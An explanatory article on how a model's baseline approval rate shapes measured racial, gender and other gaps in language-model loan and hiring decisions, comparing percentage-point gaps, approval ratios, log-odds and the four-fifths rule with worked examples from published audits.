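# How the baseline approval rate changes measured demographic gaps in language model decisions

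## What a yes/no test of a language model measures

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. Banks, employers and landlords could use these models to judge applications, and researchers want to know whether the judgments would depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. In a common test, researchers ask the model for a yes/no decision about a fictional person, then change only the demographic detail and ask again. The demographic gap is the difference in how often the model answers yes.

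The size of that gap depends on the model's response to the demographic detail, its baseline rate of yes answers, and whether the researchers state the gap in percentage points, as a ratio or in log-odds, a logarithmic scale for probabilities.

### One application, shown twice

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, turned 1,000 real American mortgage applications into short lists of facts: the type of loan, the amount, the property value, the applicant's income and debts, the state and a credit score. They made two copies of each list, which differed only in the last line, where the applicant's race was given as "White" or "Black". The prompt asked whether the lender should approve the loan, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and what interest rate to offer. Each copy was sent in a separate conversation, so the model could not compare the two.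 The researchers tested every pair at credit scores of 640, 715 and 790, which made 6,000 requests to their main model, GPT-4 Turbo. It approved 96% of the copies labeled "White" and 87% of those labeled "Black".

Since the two copies share every financial fact, a systematic difference in the answers cannot come from income or debt. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, add that a fixed model run without randomness always gives the same output for the same input. A researcher can therefore observe both the model's decision and the decision it would have made had the applicant been of another race, but can observe only one of the two with a human loan officer.

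The design comes from correspondence studies, in which employers receive matched applications that differ only in details such as the applicant's name. Social scientists have used these studies for at least fifty years to examine hiring and housing, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024). A notable criticism of the studies is that qualifications may affect two groups' chances differently.

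The measured gap depends heavily on how the prompt conveys race. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the explicit label with names that most Americans perceive as Black or white, the approval gap fell from 8.5 percentage points to 1.3. The gap also depends on the model, and the models in the mortgage experiment date from 2023 and 2024. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five much newer models job applications that differed only in the name, and found a Black–white gap in shortlisting of −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, stated race explicitly to 18 models and asked for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. Black loan applicants averaged 0.94 points more than white ones. The mortgage figures are therefore useful here for their arithmetic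 but are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### Reading the answer

One way to measure a model's decision is to look up the probability it assigns to the token "yes" at the start of its answer, which takes only one request. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues did this for 70 kinds of decision in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They calculated the approval probability by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.39, the approval probability is 0.60/0.99, or about 61%.

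The alternative is to have the model answer many times and count the yeses. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are. At temperature 1, the model draws each token in proportion to its probability, so an approval probability of 61% should produce about 61 yeses in 100 runs, give or take 5. At temperature 0, it picks the most probable token, so the same application gets a yes almost every time. Repeating the request then shows only whether the probability is above or below 50%. Bowen and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature 0 and calculated approval rates across many different applications. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that two of the services they used added some randomness even at temperature 0.

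A test that records only a model's most probable answer can miss a real effect. In an example from *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 when the prompt changes. The most probable answer is yes both times, so the test finds no difference. Repeated runs at temperature 1 would show one, with about 95 yeses in 100 runs before the change and about 85 after.

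Token probabilities may not match what the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two on multiple-choice questions and found that the first token heavily misrepresented the written answer in models trained to follow instructions. The mismatch varied a lot between models. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a small Gemma model scored 30.2% on a general-knowledge exam when graded by its first token and 50.8% when graded by its written answer, while a Mistral model scored 53.2% and 53.6%. These models are old, but it is still worth checking for a mismatch. Tamkin and colleagues confirmed that "yes" and "no" together took up more than 99% of the probability on average, so an answer would rarely open with any other word.

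Researchers can also restrict a model to two answers. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, allowed only the tokens "A" for approval and "B" for denial in a test with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed in the applicant's name. The model, Google's Gemma 3, approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decision changed with the name in 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other, so the changes nearly cancelled and left only a tiny gap. An earlier version of the same model, without instruction training, approved every application. The researchers suspect this is because the letter A is more common than B in the training text, so an approval rate may reflect something unrelated to loans.

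However researchers interpret a yes/no test, a changed answer may not be a response to the demographic detail. On 919 medical questions, Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of one model's answers, while harmless rewording changed 14.1%. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports failures that forced-choice tests, including yes/no tests, miss because the failures appear only in open-ended responses.

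### The baseline and the decision curve

The *reference profile* is the demographic description that researchers compare the others with. In the mortgage experiment it is the white applicant; Tamkin and colleagues used a white 60-year-old man. The *baseline approval rate* is the share of yes answers the model gives for the reference profile. Published tables often lead with the approval rate for all groups combined instead. For the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bowen and colleagues list an overall rate of 58%, but the rate for the copies with a white applicant, which is the baseline, was 74%.

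Baseline approval rates differ widely between models, even on identical applications. In the mortgage experiment, the pooled approval rate ranged from 58% to 100% across the eight models. The baseline also varies within a single model, because stronger applicants are more likely to be approved. The *decision curve* shows how the chance of approval changes with the strength of the case. For a lender, it might start near 0% at a very poor credit score, rise through the middle range and flatten out near 100%.

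Cook and Kazinnik plotted a small Mistral model's confidence in approving a loan against the applicant's credit score, with a separate curve for each race. The prompt, their simplest, described little more than a Black or white man walking into a bank for a loan and his credit score, which they varied from 500 to 850. Confidence was measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Below a score of 600, it was clearly higher for the Black applicant, but from about 650 upwards the two curves were nearly the same. Testing this model only at 550 would therefore have shown a large difference, while testing it only at 700 would have shown almost no difference.

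### Probability, odds and log-odds

The *odds* of approval are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. At 50% the odds are 1, at 95% they are 0.95/0.05, or 19. The *log-odds*, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

To go back from log-odds L to a probability, use p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

| Probability of approval | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
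| 5% | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| 27% | 0.37 | −1.0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 62% | 1.63 | +0.49 |
| 73% | 2.70 | +1.0 |
| 88% | 7.33 | +2.0 |
| 95% | 19.0 | +2.9 |
| 99% | 99.0 | +4.6 |

Probabilities range from 0% to 100%, while log-odds have no limits. The same step in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Going from 0 to +1 adds 23 percentage points, and going from +1 to +2 adds 15.

Log-odds are close to what a language model computes. Before it produces probabilities, the model calculates a raw score for each token. When only two answers are possible and the temperature is 1, the score for approval minus the score for denial is exactly the log-odds of approval. Tripathy and Buckmann use this difference to measure the model's confidence.

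### Three measures of one gap

Suppose a model approves the reference profile 50% of the time and another group 62% of the time.

The *percentage-point gap* is one group's approval rate minus the other's: 62 − 50 = 12 points. Statisticians call it the risk difference.

The *approval ratio* is the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's. For rates of 0.50 and 0.62, it is 0.50/0.62 = 0.81. A ratio of 1 means both groups are approved at the same rate. New York City's law on automated hiring tools uses a similar ratio, called the "impact ratio".

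The *log-odds gap* is one group's log-odds minus the other's, here 0.49 − 0 = 0.49. It equals the logarithm of the odds ratio, ln(1.63/1.00), and is 0 at parity.

All three are correct descriptions of the same two rates, and for a single pair the choice between them is mostly a matter of taste. The choice starts to matter when someone compares two pairs. Suppose the model shows its 12-point gap in one test. In another test, with easier applications, it approves 95% of the reference group and 97% of the other, a gap of 2 points. The smaller gap could mean that the model's treatment of the groups has changed, or only that the researchers tested it at a different place on its decision curve. In percentage points the gap is a sixth of its earlier size, but in log-odds it barely changes, from 0.49 to 0.53.

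The same problem arises in real data from two models in the mortgage experiment. We calculated the log-odds gaps and approval ratios below from the approval rates that Bowen and colleagues published. A minus sign means a lower approval rate for Black applicants.

| Model | White | Black | Percentage-point gap | Approval ratio | Log-odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | −32 | 0.57 | −1.4 |
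| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | −9 | 0.91 | −1.2 to −1.3 |

The older model looks more than three times as discriminatory when the gap is measured in percentage points, but the two models are nearly equal in log-odds. The calculation is rough because each rate averages over strong and weak applications. Rounding also affects the log-odds more as a rate nears 100%, which is why the result for GPT-4 Turbo is given as a range.

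The baseline approval rate does not explain every result in this experiment, however. The 2023 version of GPT-4 approved 87% of white applicants and 87% of Black applicants, although that rate left plenty of room for a gap. The two Llama 3 models also showed no clear gap in approvals, but one approved every application and the other approved 99%, so we can infer very little from their approval rates about how they would treat a borderline case. All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants.

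Interpreting the 12-point and 2-point gaps as the same treatment assumes that changing the applicant's race shifts the model's log-odds by about the same amount at every baseline approval rate. Arithmetic alone cannot establish this, so it has to be checked by testing the same model at several approval rates.

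## Why the percentage-point gap is largest near a 50% approval rate

Under the *constant-shift model*, changing an applicant's race, gender or age moves a language model's log-odds of approval by the same amount, d, at every baseline approval rate. The percentage-point gap is then largest when the baseline is near 50%.

### From a fixed shift to a gap

Write p0 for the baseline approval rate and p1 for the other group's rate. The demographic change adds d to the log-odds:

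logit p1 = logit p0 + d

Turning the log-odds back into a probability gives

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(logit p0 + d)))

If d = 0.5, the log-odds at a baseline of 50% go from 0 to 0.5. The new rate is 62.2%, a gap of 12.2 points. At a baseline of 95%, the log-odds go from 2.94 to 3.44, and the new rate is 96.9%, a gap of only 1.9 points.

The gap shrinks because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. Its slope at any point is p(1 − p). For a small shift, the gap is roughly the size of the shift times the slope:

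p1 − p0 ≈ d × p0 × (1 − p0)

The product p0 × (1 − p0) is 0.25 at a baseline of 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. A small shift in log-odds therefore produces a percentage-point gap about five times as large at 50% as at 95%, and about 25 times as large as at 99%.

The product of the approval and denial rates never exceeds 0.25, so dividing a small log-odds shift by 4 gives roughly the largest gap it can cause. The course notes *Predicted Change for a Continuous Explanatory Variable* call this the "divide by 4 rule" and apply the formula to 80,887 decisions in college football. On fourth down, a team can kick the ball or "go for it" and try to gain the yards it still needs. In the fitted statistical model, each extra yard needed lowers the log-odds of going for it by 0.21. This lowers the probability by anywhere from 5.3 percentage points, a quarter of that coefficient, to less than 0.01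 points where the decision is almost certain.

### The gap at each baseline

The table gives our calculation for a shift of 0.5, first in a group's favor and then against it. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Baseline | Rate after a shift in favor | Gap | Approximation, d × p0 × (1 − p0) | Gap after a shift against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6% | +0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 5% | 8.0% | +3.0 | 2.4 | −1.9 |
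| 25% | 35.5% | +10.5 | 9.4 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 62.2% | +12.2 | 12.5 | −12.2 |
| 75% | 83.2% | +8.2 | 9.4 | −10.5 |
| 95% | 96.9% | +1.9 | 2.4 | −3.0 |
| 99% | 99.4% | +0.4 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

The approximation uses the slope at the baseline and ignores how the slope changes as the approval rate moves away from it. It therefore underestimates the gap when the rate rises from 5%, because the curve gets steeper, and overestimates it when the rate rises from 95%, because the curve flattens.

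The largest gap comes at a baseline slightly below 50%. To see why, imagine raising the baseline a little at a time. The gap keeps growing as long as p1 rises faster than p0, and it stops growing when the two rise at the same speed, which means p1(1 − p1) = p0(1 − p0). For two different rates that happens only when p1 = 1 − p0, so the rates must lie equally far on either side of 50%. Their log-odds are then −d/2 and +d/2, and the gap is

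1 / (1 + e^(−d/2)) − 1 / (1 + e^(d/2)) = tanh(d/4)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which nearly equals its input when the input is small and never exceeds 1. For d = 0.5, the maximum gap is 12.4 points, between rates of 43.8% and 56.2%. For a much stronger shift of d = 2, the maximum gap is 46.2 points, between 26.9% and 73.1%, so the gap peaks at a baseline well below 50%.

Where the peak falls on a graph therefore depends on what the horizontal axis shows. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) discusses this choice for a psychological experiment with the same structure. People call a statement true more often if they have seen it before, and this effect is largest for statements that about half of people believe. Earlier researchers had plotted the effect against the average of the rates for seen and unseen statements,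 which puts the predicted peak at exactly 50%. Aktepe and Heck prefer to plot it against the baseline, because the average already contains part of the effect.

### Ceilings and floors

When the baseline approval rate is 95%, favorable treatment can raise it by at most 5 points. A log-odds shift of +0.5 adds 1.9 points, and a shift of +3, six times as large, adds only 4.7. A shift of −3 lowers the rate by 46 points.

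The asymmetry appears with small shifts too. At a 95% baseline, a shift of 0.5 against a group lowers its approval rate by 3.0 percentage points, while the same shift in its favor raises the rate by 1.9. The shift against the group moves the rate back towards the steep middle of the curve, and the shift in its favor moves it further onto the flat part. At a 5% baseline, the pattern reverses. A researcher who tests mostly strong applications and reports percentage points will therefore find it easier to detect discrimination against a group than equally strong discrimination in its favor.

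Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2 mostly favored women and non-white people. They note that this positive discrimination is hard to see when the baseline approval rate is 95%. They say that ceiling and floor effects "artificially reduce the amount of measured discrimination", so they analyzed log-odds instead of probabilities.

However, log-odds are hard to estimate when a model gives almost the same answer every time. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), language models chose whether a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher or a tenured professor should get access to something, such as a paywalled article. One GPT model chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. The log-odds of that choice are about 7.4, and one more exception would have lowered them to 6.7 (our calculation). Ordinary logistic regression gives unstable estimates with data like these, so the researchers used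 a version that penalizes extreme estimates. When a model's answers are this uniform, it is better to test harder cases or, where possible, read the token probabilities.

Saturation can also make a result look more certain than it is. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* reports simulations in which the measured difference between two groups that really differed shrank towards zero as scores piled up at either end of the scale. The confidence interval also narrowed, and tests for whether the difference was small enough to ignore indicated that it was.

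The same problem may affect *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which tested 11 models in ten domains and counted how often a change in the prompt flipped the decision. Flip rates were near zero in education, customer service and criminal justice, which the researchers take as a sign that developers gave these domains special attention in safety training. But the rates were near zero for every kind of change, including changes in framing and in the authority of a source, as they would be if the cases had obvious answers. The baseline approval rates in those domains would help distinguish the two explanations.

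A fixed tolerance in percentage points is also easier to meet when approval rates are near 0% or 100%. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), models decided whether to award money for complaints that stated the same facts in different styles. The largest gap, between writing styles associated with different socioeconomic status, was 0.84 points for GPT-4o-mini, just within the study's 1-point benchmark. The published approval ratio of 0.917 implies that the two rates were only about 9% and 10%. We calculate a log-odds gap of about 0.10, which at a 50% baseline would produce a gap of 2.4 points, more than twice the benchmark.

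By contrast, the small hiring gap that Vohra and Ravikiran found is more informative, because the models shortlisted 56% of applicants. At that baseline, the lower end of their interval, −0.5 points, corresponds to a log-odds shift of only −0.02. At a 99% baseline, the same −0.5 points would correspond to a shift of −0.4, enough to lower a 50% approval rate by 10 points. These calculations assume that every application has the average chance of approval. A 56% average can also come from a mixture of clear acceptances and clear rejections, in which case names would be less able to change the decisions.

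Some researchers pick test cases from the middle of the curve for this reason. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) used cases with approval rates between 25% and 75%. Average approval still fell from 54.4% to 25.0% when the model's reasoning was turned on. A constant shift of 0.5 in log-odds would produce a gap of 11.9 points at the first rate and 10.5 at the second, so staying within the 25–75% range kept the distortion modest.

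### Two meanings of "artifact"

The small percentage-point gap at a 95% baseline is a real difference in the number of applicants approved. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, added a sentence about religion to 2,500 loan applications and found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. That is about 90 extra approvals in the test, and it would be 37,000 in a million similar applications. A lender or regulator needs the percentage-point gap to work out how many people the model's behavior affects. They can't calculate this from a log-odds gap without also knowing the baseline.

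In medicine, the absolute difference in risk matters when deciding whom to treat, so its variation with baseline risk should not be dismissed as an artifact. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) describes a blood-pressure treatment that cut the five-year risk of stroke by 8 points in patients with a baseline risk of about 20%, and by 0.6 points in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5%. Doctors would need to treat 13 patients in the first group to prevent one stroke, compared with 167 in the second.

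The percentage-point gap leaves out changes that cancel out, as they nearly did in the Gemma 3 mortgage test. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, GPT-4o-mini decided two versions of the same complaint differently 3.8% of the time, but no gap between groups in that set of complaints exceeded 0.5 points.

The word "artifact" fits better when someone treats the gap as a fixed property of the language model. If a lender starts taking weaker applicants and the baseline falls from 95% to 50%, a constant shift of 0.5 in a group's favor raises the gap from 1.9 points to 12.2. Anyone who took the earlier gap of about 2 points as the model's bias would conclude that the model had become six times as biased.

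Statisticians disagree about whether to call this growth an *interaction*. If the term means that the effect of one variable on the probability depends on another variable, then the constant-shift model contains an interaction, even though d never changes. The course notes *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* argue against this usage, at least for substantive claims, because it allows a significant interaction when the statistical model has no interaction term. For language models, it is clearer to report both that the gap in approvals depends on the baseline and that the shift in log-odds may not.

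### The constant shift is an assumption

Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, derive the same hump-shaped curve for medical treatments, with the greatest benefit for patients at moderate risk. They warn that the result depends strongly on the model they assumed. If a treatment instead multiplied every patient's risk by the same ratio, the benefit would keep growing with the baseline rather than peak in the middle. The two stroke groups fit a constant risk ratio, at 0.6 in both, but their odds ratios of 0.60 and 0.55 are also close. Two baselines below 50% are not enough to tell whether the risk ratio or the odds ratio is constant. A constant percentage-point gap, however, cannot hold at every baseline, because adding 12 points to 95% would exceed 100%.

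In loan experiments with language models, Bowen and colleagues found larger racial disparities for riskier loans. A constant shift could produce this pattern in approvals if a model approves most ordinary applications, because riskier ones would then have approval rates closer to 50%. But the models could also have responded more strongly to race when the loan was risky. Cook and Kazinnik's results give some reason to take the second explanation seriously. They found that the racial gap in a model's suggested interest rates also narrowed at credit scores above 650, and interest rates have no 100% ceiling that would shrink the gap.

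Fitting a constant-shift model cannot show that the gap is largest near a 50% approval rate, because the model's curve peaks there whatever the data look like. Political scientists call the squeezing of effects near 0% and 100% "compression". Rainey (2015), in *Compression and Conditional Effects*, showed that researchers who wrongly expect compression and build it into their model without checking are biased towards finding it. Rainey proposes adding a *product term*, which here is the demographic variable multiplied by the strength of the application, so that the log-odds shift can vary between weak and strong applications. This removed most of the bias in Rainey's simulations.

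A peak near 50% is also weak evidence for a constant shift. For the truth experiment, Aktepe and Heck compared a constant shift with three alternatives, in which the shift was larger for plausible statements, for implausible ones, or for those in the middle. An earlier analysis had supported the constant shift because the 95% interval for the peak, 49% to 59%, included 50%. But a larger shift for statements in the middle could put the peak at 55%, which is also within that interval. When Aktepe and Heck fitted all four models to the individual answers, the constant shift was clearly favored in two datasets, with probabilities of 98% and over 99%, assuming all four were equally likely beforehand. The answers were human judgments about trivia, so the study shows how to run the comparison but is not evidence about how language models treat race or gender.

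Their constant shift was also on the probit scale, which is similar to log-odds but based on the normal distribution. A shift that is constant on one scale is not quite constant on the other. By our calculation, a probit shift of 0.3 equals a log-odds shift of 0.48 at a baseline of 50% and 0.68 at 95%. The two scales differ most near 0% and 100%, where yes/no answers provide the least information about which scale is right.

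If a model favors a group when applications are weak and disfavors it when they are strong, no change of scale can make the two effects equal, because the higher of two rates stays higher on any scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes this point about genes whose effect changes direction with the environment. No single number, in percentage points or in log-odds, could describe how such a model treats the group.

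## How approval ratios and the four-fifths rule depend on the baseline

The approval ratio also changes with the baseline, but differently from the percentage-point gap. When the log-odds gap between two groups stays fixed, the ratio is lowest where approvals are rare and rises steadily towards 1 as they become more common. A strict process can therefore fail a legal threshold such as four-fifths while a lenient one with the same log-odds gap passes.

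### From a log-odds gap to a ratio

Write q for the approval rate of the less-approved group, h for the rate of the more-approved group, and d for the size of the log-odds gap between them. The odds of approval are e^d times as high in the more-approved group:

h / (1 − h) = e^d × q / (1 − q)

Solving for h gives

h = q × e^d / (1 − q + q × e^d)

and dividing q by h gives

approval ratio = q / h = e^(−d) + q × (1 − e^(−d))

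For a fixed d, the ratio rises linearly with q, from about e^(−d) when the model approves almost nobody (0.61 for d = 0.5) to about 1 when it approves almost everybody.

The rate q is the baseline only if the reference profile belongs to the less-approved group. If the shift goes against the other group, the baseline is h and the formula becomes 1 / (e^d − h × (e^d − 1)). The difference is usually small. At a baseline of 20%, a shift of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.69 if it favors the other group and 0.66 if it goes against that group.

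We can do the same for denials. The *denial ratio* here is the higher denial rate divided by the lower one:

denial ratio = (1 − q) / (1 − h) = 1 + q × (e^d − 1)

It starts at 1 when approvals are rare and grows towards e^d as they become common. The table gives our calculation for d = 0.5.

| Less-approved group | More-approved group | Approval ratio | Denial ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.61 | 1.01 |
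| 20% | 29.2% | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| 49% | 61.3% | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 0.98 | 1.62 |

With this gap, the approval ratio is below four-fifths whenever the less-approved group's rate is under about 49%. A log-odds gap smaller than 0.22 can't bring the true ratio below 0.80, because e^(−0.22) is about 0.80. A process that approves at least 80% of the less-approved group passes the four-fifths rule whatever the gap, since the other group's rate cannot exceed 100%. A log-odds gap of 2, which would separate rates of 27% and 73% in the middle of the curve, satisfies the rule once the less-approved group's rate is above 77%.

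### Counting approvals or counting denials

In the table, a process with approval rates of 20% and 29.2% looks more unequal than one with rates of 80% and 86.8% if we compare the ratios of approval rates, but less unequal if we compare the ratios of denial rates. The log-odds gap is 0.5 in both.

This reversal occurs in the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues. The Black-to-white approval ratios were 0.57 for the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.91 for GPT-4 Turbo, which makes the older model look far worse. But GPT-4 Turbo had the larger gap in denials. It denied Black applicants about 3.3 times as often as white applicants (13% against 4%), compared with 2.2 times for GPT-3.5 Turbo (58% against 26%). Because the published rates are rounded, the GPT-4 Turbo figure could be anywhere from 2.8 to 3.9 by our calculation, but that whole range is above the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure.

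The two ratios are linked. Dividing the denial ratio by the approval ratio gives the odds ratio, e^d, so in logarithms

d = ln(denial ratio) − ln(approval ratio)

Both terms on the right add to the gap, because the approval ratio is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. For d = 0.5, when the less-approved group's rate is 5%, the approval ratio accounts for 0.47 of the gap and the denial ratio for 0.03. When that rate is 95%, the gap is still 0.5, but the approval ratio accounts for 0.02 of it and the denial ratio for 0.48.

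Readers of a published ratio therefore need to know which outcome the researchers counted. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, divided one group's rate by another's for conventional prediction models in several fields. In the law school data, the predicted outcome was passing the bar exam, so a ratio below 0.8 meant that the model predicted a lower pass rate for minority applicants. In the two lending datasets, the outcome was default, so a ratio above 1 was the adverse result.

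### Scanlan's argument

James Scanlan, an American lawyer, has argued for decades, including in *Can We Actually Measure Health Disparities?* (2006), that this pattern undermines much of the research on group disparities. He says that as an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to grow, while the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. For instance, as a disease becomes less deadly, the ratio of the two groups' death rates tends to rise while the ratio of their survival rates moves towards 1. Researchers with the same data can then report either a growing or a shrinking disparity, depending on which ratio they use.

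Suppose two groups take a pass/fail test, and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread but with averages half a standard deviation apart. If 80% of the higher-scoring group pass, about 63% of the other group do, for a pass ratio of 0.79. If the examiners lower the cutoff until 95% of the first group pass, the second group's pass rate rises to 87% and the ratio to 0.92, which clears the four-fifths threshold. But the ratio of the second group's failure rate to the first's also rises, from 1.8 to 2.5. Scanlan has applied this to lending, arguing that regulators who press banks to relax their standards should expect the relative difference in denials to grow.

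Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) accept the arithmetic but conclude, in *Using Relative and Absolute Measures for Monitoring Health Inequalities*, that both kinds of measure are still useful if researchers take the overall level of the outcome into account. They compared rich and poor households in 43 developing countries on child mortality, immunization and care during pregnancy and birth. Both relative and absolute inequality tended to vary with how common the outcome was, but some countries had low mortality along with low relative inequality.

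Keppel, Pamuk and colleagues (2005), in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities*, recommended stating every indicator as an adverse event when comparing across indicators, such as the share of children not vaccinated. This stops researchers from picking whichever version suits them, the favorable or the adverse, but the ratio still depends on the baseline because it tends to grow as the adverse outcome becomes rarer.

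The equation linking the two ratios shows when it matters whether we count approvals or denials. If the approval ratio falls and the denial ratio rises, the log-odds gap must have grown, so the choice doesn't matter. If both ratios rise, as they did when the examiners lowered the cutoff, the log-odds gap could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same, so it has to be calculated.

### The four-fifths rule

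The best-known threshold for an approval ratio is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with three other federal agencies. The Guidelines cover hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. If any race, sex or ethnic group has a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of *adverse impact*. A selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory under the Guidelines unless the employer has validated it, usually by showing that it relates to job performance.

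The four-fifths threshold has exceptions. A smaller difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. One review of the rules, *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, calls four-fifths an arbitrary rule of thumb and says the section does not discuss significance testing. That criticism is a little unfair because the exceptions mention statistical significance, but the section does not prescribe a test or specify a sample size.

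The agencies usually look first at the whole selection process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they don't normally examine each step. This matters for a language model that does only the first screening. Ratios multiply across steps, so a lenient screening step can pass the four-fifths rule on its own and still contribute to a process that fails it. Suppose a process has three steps, and each one passes 80% of one group and 86.8% of the other, a ratio of 0.92. Over the whole process, 51% of the first group and 65% of the second succeed, a ratio of 0.78.

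Although the four-fifths rule concerns employment, researchers often apply it elsewhere. Narla notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, does not adopt the rule, so 0.8 is only a convention for loan decisions. Another common convention treats a gap of less than 10 percentage points as acceptable. The two cutoffs coincide only at rates of 40% and 50%, so other pairs of rates can pass one test and fail the other. Rates of 6% and 10% fail the ratio test at 0.60 but pass the gap test at 4 points. The reverse is true of rates of 80% and 95%, which have a ratio of 0.84 and a gap of 15 points.

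### What personnel psychologists found

Personnel psychologists noticed that approval ratios depend on the selection rate long before anyone tested language models. They usually measure group differences on hiring tests by the *standardized difference*, the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Sackett and Ellingson (1997), in *The Effects of Forming Multi-Predictor Composites on Group Differences and Adverse Impact*, calculated the approval ratios that a given standardized difference produces at various selection rates. We calculated the table below by the same method, assuming normal distributions with equal spread and one cutoff for everyone.

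| Standardized difference | Higher-scoring group selected at 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups' average test scores, which psychologists call small, fails the four-fifths rule when the employer selects a tenth of the higher-scoring group. A difference of 0.5 passes when the employer selects nine-tenths of that group. An employer could therefore change whether the same test passes by hiring more or fewer people.

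If scores are normally distributed, approval ratios fall further under very strict selection than the log-odds formula predicts. With a constant log-odds gap d, the ratio never drops below e^(−d). Normal distributions have no such floor, because their upper tails thin out so quickly that the higher-scoring group dominates the highest scores. For example, with a standardized difference of 0.2, the ratio is 0.84 when half of the higher-scoring group is approved. That matches a log-odds gap of 0.32, which would keep the ratio above 0.73 at any approval rate, but the normal model gives 0.58 when only 1% of the higher-scoring group is approved. Both models predict lower ratios under stricter selection but differ in how low the ratio can go, and researchers would need a great many decisions at very low approval rates to tell which is right for a particular language model.

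Strict selection also makes the ratio noisy in modest samples. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, urge caution in using the rule. Suppose two groups of 200 applicants have exactly the same chance of selection. If that chance is 10%, random variation alone produces a ratio below 0.80 in roughly 45% of tests (our calculation), but at 80% this almost never happens. The ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, so chance differences in either direction reduce it. Matched pairs reduce the noise because both groups then contain the same applications, but a low ratio at a low approval rate still needs a confidence interval.

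Selection rates can vary widely in real tests. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used an open-weight language model with 4 billion parameters to classify people in four public datasets, and applied the four-fifths rule among other checks. The model selected 90.4% of the mortgage applications but only 0.094% of the records in a task about employment status, or about 71 people out of 75,763. With so few people selected, changing a few answers could substantially change the ratio between groups. Zhang and Chu call this a poor operating point.

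The same threshold also corresponds to very different log-odds gaps at these two rates. If the more-approved group's rate were 90.4%, the other group would fail the rule only if its rate were below 72.3%, a log-odds gap of about 1.3. If the more-approved group's rate were 0.094%, a gap of about 0.22 would be enough to fail.

In another of Zhang and Chu's results, the selection rate affected whether a model passed a limit on the percentage-point gap. Running a 24-billion-parameter model at lower numerical precision raised the share of people it selected in the employment task from 45% to 54%. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 points to 4.2, below the study's limit of 5, so the model passed. When they held the number of people selected at its earlier level, the model failed again. The constant-shift model would not have predicted the smaller gap, because its curve is almost equally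 steep at 45% and 54%. The change was also small enough that sampling error could explain it.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The city's rules define the impact ratio as the selection rate for one category of people divided by the rate for the most-selected category. Auditors calculate it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.6 does not fail the audit, but the employer has to publish the result.

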